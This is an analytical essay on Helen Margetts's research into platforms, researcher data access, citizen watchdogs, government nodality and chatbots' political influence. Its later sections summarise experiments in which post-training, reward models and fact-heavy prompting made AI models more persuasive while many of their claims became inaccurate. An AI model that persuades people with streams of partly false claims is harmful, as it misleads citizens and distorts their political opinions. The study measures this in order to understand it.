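Most of these proposals depend on knowing how platforms affect politics. Researchers need data to find this out, as Margetts argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* in April 2017. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A ‘stranglehold’ on the data that could help explain political extremism* (2017) reports that about 128 million Americans had produced 8.8 billion likes, posts, comments and shares about the 2016 election on Facebook alone. Political scientists in principle had more evidence than ever before, but they could use hardly any of it. In *The acoustics of social media*, Carrigan reports in his summary of her article that Twitter was the only big platform open to researchers without the company's cooperation.

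Facebook had become wary after the press accused it of manipulating emotions in an experiment that changed how many sad items appeared in people's feeds. Margetts found this "strange", because the company constantly tests changes to its feed to increase use and revenue. She has a point about the double standard, though users had not knowingly agreed to either kind of test.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 led Facebook to guard its data more closely. A Cambridge academic had collected Facebook users' data through an app that was supposedly for research, and the data ended up with a firm that worked for Trump's campaign. Facebook also announced a plan to share some data with academics, which Margetts welcomed, and she called for more partnerships with the companies. The experiments on the 2020 US election show what such partnerships can achieve, but also the weakness of relying on them,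 since Meta had to agree before anyone could change its feeds.

Access then shrank. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). NetLab UFRJ's *The Data Transparency Crisis* gives an idea of the cost. A well-known 2018 study, which Margetts cites for its finding that false news travels faster than true news on Twitter, used more than 4.5 million posts, plus another 10 million for modelling. Academics could once collect that many for free, but under the prices introduced in 2023 they would have needed a plan costing $42,500 a month.

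The European Union has gone furthest in making data access a legal right. Orben, Dommett and colleagues (2026) explain in *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* that Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request public and non-public data from the largest platforms. The Act has applied in full since February 2024, and further rules in 2025 set out how requests work. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right is still far from secure, and the title of Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* describes the whole framework.

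Britain has not yet used its power to make rules on researchers' access. The section of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 headed *Information for research about online safety matters* allows ministers to write these rules and requires Parliament to approve the first set. In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had not yet published a consultation on the rules (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). Boutopoulou still described the consultation as "forthcoming" in September.

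That month an expert taskforce recommended three ways to improve access to social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Regulators should clarify when researchers may scrape public posts, which means copying them automatically. It should be easier for users to donate their own data. A new independent body should vet researchers and manage access to data that only the companies hold. Orben and colleagues report that researchers currently cannot answer basic questions, such as who is active in an election campaign, and that those who scrape risk being sued.

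Even if ministers act, the British power may not cover the questions that interest Margetts most. It concerns research into "online safety", which does not obviously include why one petition takes off while another fails. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Democracy today requires access to social media data* is closer to her view, as it asks the government to regulate platforms as "democratically critical companies".

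Ofcom can already demand information for its own work. Meta, X and TikTok challenged its demands for data on content moderation, but the High Court ruled against them at the end of October 2026 because they had not shown that the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. The ruling does not give academics access to the data.

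Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act* puts the technology industry's case for resisting wider access. It warns that researchers could identify people by combining datasets, that hostile states could pose as researchers, and that open-ended requests could be very expensive. It suggests starting with totals and averages. Cambridge Analytica shows that the worry about misuse is reasonable, but totals would be of little use for studying chain reactions, because researchers need to know who saw what, and in what order. The taskforce's proposal for vetted access in a secure setting deals with the privacy problem and keeps that detail.

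### Citizens as watchdogs

Ordinary people use platforms to monitor the government, although researchers struggle to monitor the platforms themselves. In a May 2026 paper, *‘Digital citizen vigilance’ makes republican theory real*, the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy and Margetts build a theory of democracy on this use of platforms. They argue that digital tools have made the old republican ideal of citizen vigilance practical.

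The ideal comes from republicanism, a theory of freedom unrelated to the US party. Its best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. Officials have such power unless citizens watch them constantly. In the nineteenth century Jeremy Bentham imagined a "Public Opinion Tribunal" made up of everyone interested in public affairs. Critics thought this utopian, because few people have the time to keep watch over a government.

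Dunleavy and Margetts argue that phones and social media have removed most of the difficulty of complaining about officials. Someone treated badly by an official can film the incident, post it and find others with the same complaint. Each repost is a tiny act, but officials can see the number of reposts rising and have a reason to respond before it rises further. Most such complaints concern small failures in public services, and Dunleavy and Margetts say that officials have fixed many of these quickly.

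Its main example is from early 2026, when federal immigration agents shot dead two US citizens in Minneapolis. Government spokespeople called the victims "domestic terrorists", but bystanders' videos contradicted this account and forced the release of official footage. Dunleavy and Margetts credit the backlash with driving the agents out of Minnesota and, later, with the sacking of the Homeland Security Secretary.

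Striking cases are not enough to support the general claim. As with petitions, the failures are easy to overlook, and the paper does not count the complaints that officials ignored. Some of its other evidence is weak. Dunleavy and Margetts argue that new media may more than make up for the decline of traditional journalism, citing a large language model's estimate that there are 600 million blogs. Even an exact count would not show how many blogs report on a local council. Dunleavy and Margetts admit that research is "in its infancy", yet conclude that the gains have been "overwhelmingly positive".

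They are more careful about the downsides, and give at least one for each of the 11 republican virtues they discuss. Easy participation helps malicious people as much as public-spirited ones. Constant criticism can breed cynicism, put people off public service and make governments too timid to make hard decisions. Online crowds pass judgement before anyone has established the facts. People with irrational beliefs can find one another and organise, while those without money or skills are left out. The paper also describes "community correction" of abuse and falsehood as "relatively weak", a less favourable view of volunteers than Margetts took in 2019.

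The most serious problem is ownership. Dunleavy and Margetts warn that the rich owners of platforms, such as Musk with X and Trump with Truth Social, may promote views they like, demote those they dislike and protect themselves from criticism. Users who leave lose their followers and everything else they have built up. Dunleavy and Margetts conclude in a footnote that users "are clearly dominated" by the companies. On Pettit's definition, this holds even if an owner never touches the algorithm, because having the power to do so is enough. Citizens who use platforms to guard against one kind of domination would therefore be subject to another.

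Dunleavy and Margetts respond by attaching conditions to their claims. Social media make citizens less dependent on others in an "appropriately regulated" democracy. They protect citizens from domination if a platform's owner does not manipulate its algorithm, and they improve public debate where regulation is suitable and democracy is not in decline. But Dunleavy and Margetts also say that the platform companies, with the US government's support, have forced lax regulation on most liberal democracies. If so, the conditions are often not met, and Runciman's fear of corporate power looks better founded than Margetts allowed in 2020.

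Part of the argument holds even without the conditions. The paper treats the United States as a democracy in decline with weak regulation, yet its best example happened there. Video of a shooting is hard to dispute, and no single platform owner could easily have suppressed it, because people could copy it to many platforms and newspapers and broadcasters could show it. Courts, journalists and elected politicians could also act on what it showed. Exposing a specific abuse by officials seems to depend on these things more than on well-regulated platforms.

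The larger claims about fair debate and freedom from domination do depend on regulation. This makes the argument circular, because citizens need good platforms to keep the government honest, but the platforms will stay good only if an honest government regulates them. Dunleavy and Margetts reply that the dangers would be greater if nobody kept watch. That is a good reason for citizens to keep filming and complaining, but doing so gives them little protection when the platform's owner and the government are allied.

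## From social media to AI

Companies that run chatbots now also influence what citizens learn about politics, and Margetts has responded to the alarm about AI much as she did to the alarm about social media. *AI and the Democratic Information Environment* (Margetts, 2026), the abstract of a talk in Cambridge, begins by comparing AI with social media, because people widely associate both with democratic decline. The democratic information environment consists of the sources and channels through which citizens and governments learn about politics and each other. Margetts lists the harms that researchers fear, including disinformation, polarisation and a state that knows less about its citizens. She also cites early evidence that AI can improve democratic discussion, and proposes a research programme to measure the effects. In June 2026 LSE appointed her to lead a new Global Institute for Technology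 and Society.

A year earlier, she had planned a more pointed argument for a talk that never took place, *How do we protect the democratic information environment in an AI-powered world?* (2025). In the abstract, she suggested that hype about AI has effects of its own, that targeted political persuasion may work less well than people claim, and that small AI models can be as persuasive as large ones. She thought the real threat might come from slower changes, as people start to mistrust all information and grow afraid to express political opinions online.

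As in her 2016 essay on Brexit and Trump, Margetts takes a popular story about a technology, asks whether the proposed mechanism works, and looks for older causes. Her 2020 lecture in Düsseldorf had already criticised scholars for first treating digital technology as a neutral tool and later blaming it for the approaching end of democracy. She told Pearson that Alan Turing would have found the wilder talk of AI utopia and dystopia "completely muddying".

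Margetts carried the pattern of her argument over to AI without the label "chaotic pluralism", which neither abstract uses. The May 2026 paper on citizen vigilance comes closest to connecting her earlier theory to AI. In it, Dunleavy and Margetts cite the petition research and say that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, help citizens challenge the government's monopoly of information and expertise. They do not ask whether AI makes political movements larger, faster or harder to predict. Margetts does apply another concept to AI, one that predates her work on social media.

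### Nodality

In 1983 the political scientist Christopher Hood sorted the tools of government into four types: nodality, authority, treasure and organisation. Nodality is a government's position at the centre of information networks, which lets it be seen, heard and informed. In a drought, for example, a government can ask people to save water (nodality), ban hosepipes (authority), pay for rainwater tanks (treasure) or send out tankers (organisation). In slides for a talk, Margetts (2015) called nodality the cheapest of the four and the one that troubles citizens least.

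Governments used to have nodality almost automatically because everyone had to deal with them, but the web brought competition. Margetts was already describing search engines as gatekeepers in one of her lectures, according to notes published on the blog ICTlogy (2007). She reported experiments in which 56 per cent of answers came from government sources when people could search anywhere, and only a minority came from direct.gov.uk, then the British government's main website. *Governing from the Centre?* used similar experiments and software that followed links to compare the websites of the Australian, American and British foreign ministries.

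Social media then gave nodality to ordinary people. In *How rediscovering nodality can improve democratic governance in a digital world*, Margetts and John (2024) call the growth of citizens' nodality the decisive change. They argue that it can strengthen the government's nodality as well as compete with it, partly because citizens can challenge officials' claims. A ministry that corrects its mistakes in public may become a source worth listening to, but one that ignores its critics would gain nothing.

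In *Who is driving the conversation?* (Castro-Gonzalez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), Margetts and several colleagues tried to measure who has nodality on Twitter. They collected a year of tweets, starting in January 2022, by 581 British MPs and 8,606 journalists. They chose four topics: the war in Ukraine, the cost of living, Brexit and COVID-19. For each topic, they mapped who retweeted, mentioned or replied to whom, and made a second map of the same people's interactions on everything else.

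People central on both maps have what the team calls inherent nodality, which comes from their position. Boris Johnson, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer were prominent whatever the topic. People central only on the topic's own map have active nodality, which they earn by taking part. Zarah Sultana, then a Labour backbencher, was central to the conversation about the cost of living but not to the others.

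The team then tested whether nodality goes with influence, using a score for each group X against everyone else, Y:

influence = T(X→Y) / H(Y) − T(Y→X) / H(X)

H is how uncertain a group's activity is from one moment to the next. T(X→Y) is how much knowing what X did just before reduces the uncertainty about Y, beyond what Y's own past reveals. If X's tweets removed 12 per cent of the uncertainty about Y, and Y's removed 3 per cent of the uncertainty about X, X would score 9 per cent.

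The shadow cabinet scored 9.4 per cent on the cost of living, while the cabinet scored almost zero. The cabinet led on Ukraine with 6.5 per cent. Opposition backbenchers and the most-followed journalists led on Brexit and COVID-19, but scored below 2 per cent. Both kinds of nodality were associated with more influence. Ministers therefore had a built-in advantage on every topic but could lose the lead on a topic they preferred to avoid.

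This "influence" score measures only prediction. If the shadow cabinet reacted faster than others to each rise in energy bills, it would seem to lead a conversation that the rises had started. The division into two kinds of nodality is also partly a product of the method, because the team tried 255 combinations of measurements and kept only those that produced the pattern it expected. Castro-Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they counted tweets without analysing their content, and that they studied only elites on one declining platform.

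### When a chatbot answers

Suppose someone wants to know whether they qualify for a benefit. On a government website, they read the department's information under its own name. A search engine lists other sources beside it, and a social media feed adds other people's experiences and shows how many agree with them. A chatbot may draw on all of these but gives one answer in its own words, so the person may get the department's information without seeing that it came from the department.

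Nodality also brings information to governments, because they learn from the questions people ask. A department can see which of its pages people visit and where they give up. If people ask a chatbot instead, the company that runs it receives that information. This may be part of what Margetts means by a possible weakening of the state's "information capacity" in her 2026 abstract, though the abstract does not explain the mechanism.

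Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. Margetts gave Pearson the example of a chatbot that offers bad legal advice. The fault might lie with the company that built the chatbot, the one that deployed it or the one that developed the underlying model. She expects the benefits to be unequal too, since people with more money and skill can use better versions.

Her Twitter method would not work here, because it depends on public interactions. The experiments she described in 2007 would be easier to adapt. Researchers could give people questions about public services, let them use a chatbot, and record how many answers came from the government, how many were right and whether people knew the source. If people got correct official information without noticing its source, government nodality would have fallen, and a study that checked only accuracy would miss this.

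### How persuasive is a chatbot?

Margetts's doubts about targeted persuasion rest partly on research she did with Kobi Hackenburg, then a doctoral student at Oxford. Their *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2023) tested whether AI persuades people better when it tailors messages to them. A later paper counts this study among those that found limited, context-dependent or no evidence of such an advantage. A 2025 study they wrote with colleagues found that increasing model size brought diminishing gains in persuasion when people read a single message. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were early and people increasingly hold conversations with AI.

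The later paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), studied conversations in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Margetts is one of its ten authors, but her only credited contribution is reviewing and editing the text, so the findings are better read as evidence about her argument than as her own work.

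Each participant rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings. A conversation with GPT-4.5 had an effect of about 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 for a 200-word message written by the same model. For another model, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

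Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know what makes a model more persuasive. Companies train a model on a vast amount of text, then adjust its behaviour in a stage called post-training. The researchers compared versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this stage. They also post-trained some models themselves, in one case by adding a "reward model", which predicts how persuasive each of several possible replies will be and picks the best. They assessed 466,769 claims with the help of AI and professional fact-checkers.

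| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.6 | Higher in open models, mixed in commercial ones |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained to copy persuasive conversations | No clear effect | +4.9 |
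| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Tailoring to the individual | +0.4 | Not reported |

Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and prompting (the instructions given to the model) by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring worked, but never added more than one point, which supports Margetts's suspicion that people overrate targeting. The results give less support to her planned claim about small models, because larger models were more persuasive when post-trained in the same way. However, a small model with a reward model could match or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

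Persuasive models worked mostly by making many factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion, and instructing a model to use facts worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to moral values. The researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, so other features of fact-filled replies may explain part of the effect.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. Under other instructions, 78 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, but only 62 per cent were when it was told to use facts. The falsehoods do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Training on persuasive conversations even made models more accurate, so making a model more persuasive does not always make it less accurate.

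With every feature set for maximum persuasion, the estimated effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. A 26-point shift would take someone from 30, clearly opposed, to 56, slightly in favour. About 30 per cent of the claims in such conversations would be inaccurate.

Margetts was therefore right to doubt the popular view that political persuasion relies on secret psychological profiles, but the danger of such persuasion may still be real. Fears of AI persuasion grew out of stories about Cambridge Analytica and these profiles. The experiments suggest that a model can persuade most people without a profile, by giving them a stream of plausible facts.

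The experiments cannot establish how often this would happen outside a survey. Participants were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues stress that people may not choose to sit through long political arguments with a chatbot. Participants continued for an average of seven turns when two would have earned the fee, but a campaign would first have to attract busy people. A company whose chatbot people already use has an easier task, since some users will ask it about politics anyway.

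The experiments also measured opinions a few minutes later or, for some participants, after a month, and did not track how anyone voted. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. The team expected persuasiveness to keep rising, mainly through better post-training, but thought people might resist beyond some point.

### Mistrust and silence

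Margetts's alternative worry, that people will trust nothing and say nothing, needs the same scrutiny. Her 2025 abstract mentions research on mistrust but gives no figures. Her point about hype suggests that if experts keep warning that anything might be fake, people may also stop believing what is true, even if they have seen few fakes. Researchers could test this by showing some people the warnings and others the fakes, then comparing how much each group trusts accurate news.

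There is better evidence on whether online harms discourage people from voicing political views. *Understanding gender differences in experiences and concerns surrounding online harms* (2024), from a team at the Alan Turing Institute, reports a representative survey of 2,000 British adults. Women were more afraid than men of seeing each of 15 kinds of harmful content, and less comfortable expressing political opinions online. *Gendered Inequalities in Online Harms* (2024) found that people who feared misogynistic abuse were less comfortable voicing political views.

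A single survey cannot reveal a trend, so neither result shows that people are "increasingly" fearful, the word used in the 2025 abstract. The results also don't show that AI is to blame. Fear may cause silence, as the researchers think plausible, but people who dislike arguing online may also be more afraid of abuse.

If fear does silence people, it also matters for Margetts's older theory. When women hold back more than men, the visible count of likes and shares understates support for causes that women favour, which may discourage others from joining. The loss could grow with each step of the chain, even without fake accounts.

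### Feeds show a crowd, chats do not

Margetts's comparison between AI and social media has a weakness that can be inferred from her own theory, though she has not made this argument herself. In her theory, political turbulence depends on social information, or information about what other people are doing, and a private conversation with a chatbot does not show the user what anyone else is doing.

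Someone alone with a chatbot does not see what other people choose, much like the listeners in the music experiment who could not see the download counts and spread their choices more evenly. By this reasoning, a shift from feeds to chatbots should make politics calmer.

But people who use the same chatbot are not independent of its maker. If a million people each consult a different adviser, the advisers' biases will tend to cancel out, but if they all consult one model that leans slightly to one side, the biases add up. Opinion could then move a long way without any cascade. The company's choices in post-training would help determine the direction, so politics might become more predictable but less equal.

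Private chats with a chatbot can also set off public chain reactions. In Granovetter's example, one person's threshold decided whether the whole group joined. A chatbot that made this person a little bolder could start the movement without mentioning anyone else. Real crowds are less delicately balanced, but a chatbot could still affect them without conveying social information.

A chatbot may also restore social information, for example by searching the web and telling a user that a petition is about to reach 100,000 signatures. The user then depends on the model for a number that a petition site would show directly, and the model may get it wrong or leave it out.

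AI can also change the counts themselves. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, David Altman (2026) describes campaigners who use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. If a campaign can collect signatures with much less effort, each signature is weaker evidence of how many people care. People who know this may discount every count, which would weaken honest movements along with artificial ones, while others may join a cause because its support looks larger than it is.

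The persuasion experiments cannot show which of these effects is strongest, because they measured what individuals thought, not what they then did in front of others. A better test would give a persuasive chatbot to randomly chosen communities, then track signatures on a real petition among its users and among their friends who had never used it. If signatures also rose among the friends, private persuasion would have led to public turbulence. If they rose only among the users, the analogy with social media would be misleading.

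### A different danger

Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, and Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, worry less about what citizens read than about who governs. In *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (2024), they warn that democracies could lose control of key functions of the state, or that political and economic power could end up in very few hands. Allen and Margetts discussed the subject in May 2025 on the Constitution Unit's panel *AI and democracy* (2025), with Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

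The persuasion experiments offer some support for both of Allen and Weyl's fears. Large gains in persuasiveness came from post-training that only a few companies can apply to the most advanced models, which favours concentration of power. Yet a reward model made an open model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a leading commercial model from the previous year. This favours the wide spread of the same persuasive power, including to people whom no government can easily supervise. A rule aimed only at the largest companies would not address this second problem.

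Allen and Weyl's concern also covers a case that research on persuasion would miss. If a government department relies on one company's model to answer the public, sort applications and advise officials, the company could gain a great deal of power over the department without changing a single voter's mind. In a separate paper, *Rethinking AI for Good Governance*, Margetts (2022) examines how governments can use AI to detect problems, predict events and make decisions, and warns that AI threatens transparency, fairness and accountability. She recommends that governments develop AI specifically for their own purposes, with a public ethos. Whether they can do so while private companies own the most capable models is a harder question than whether chatbots can persuade people.
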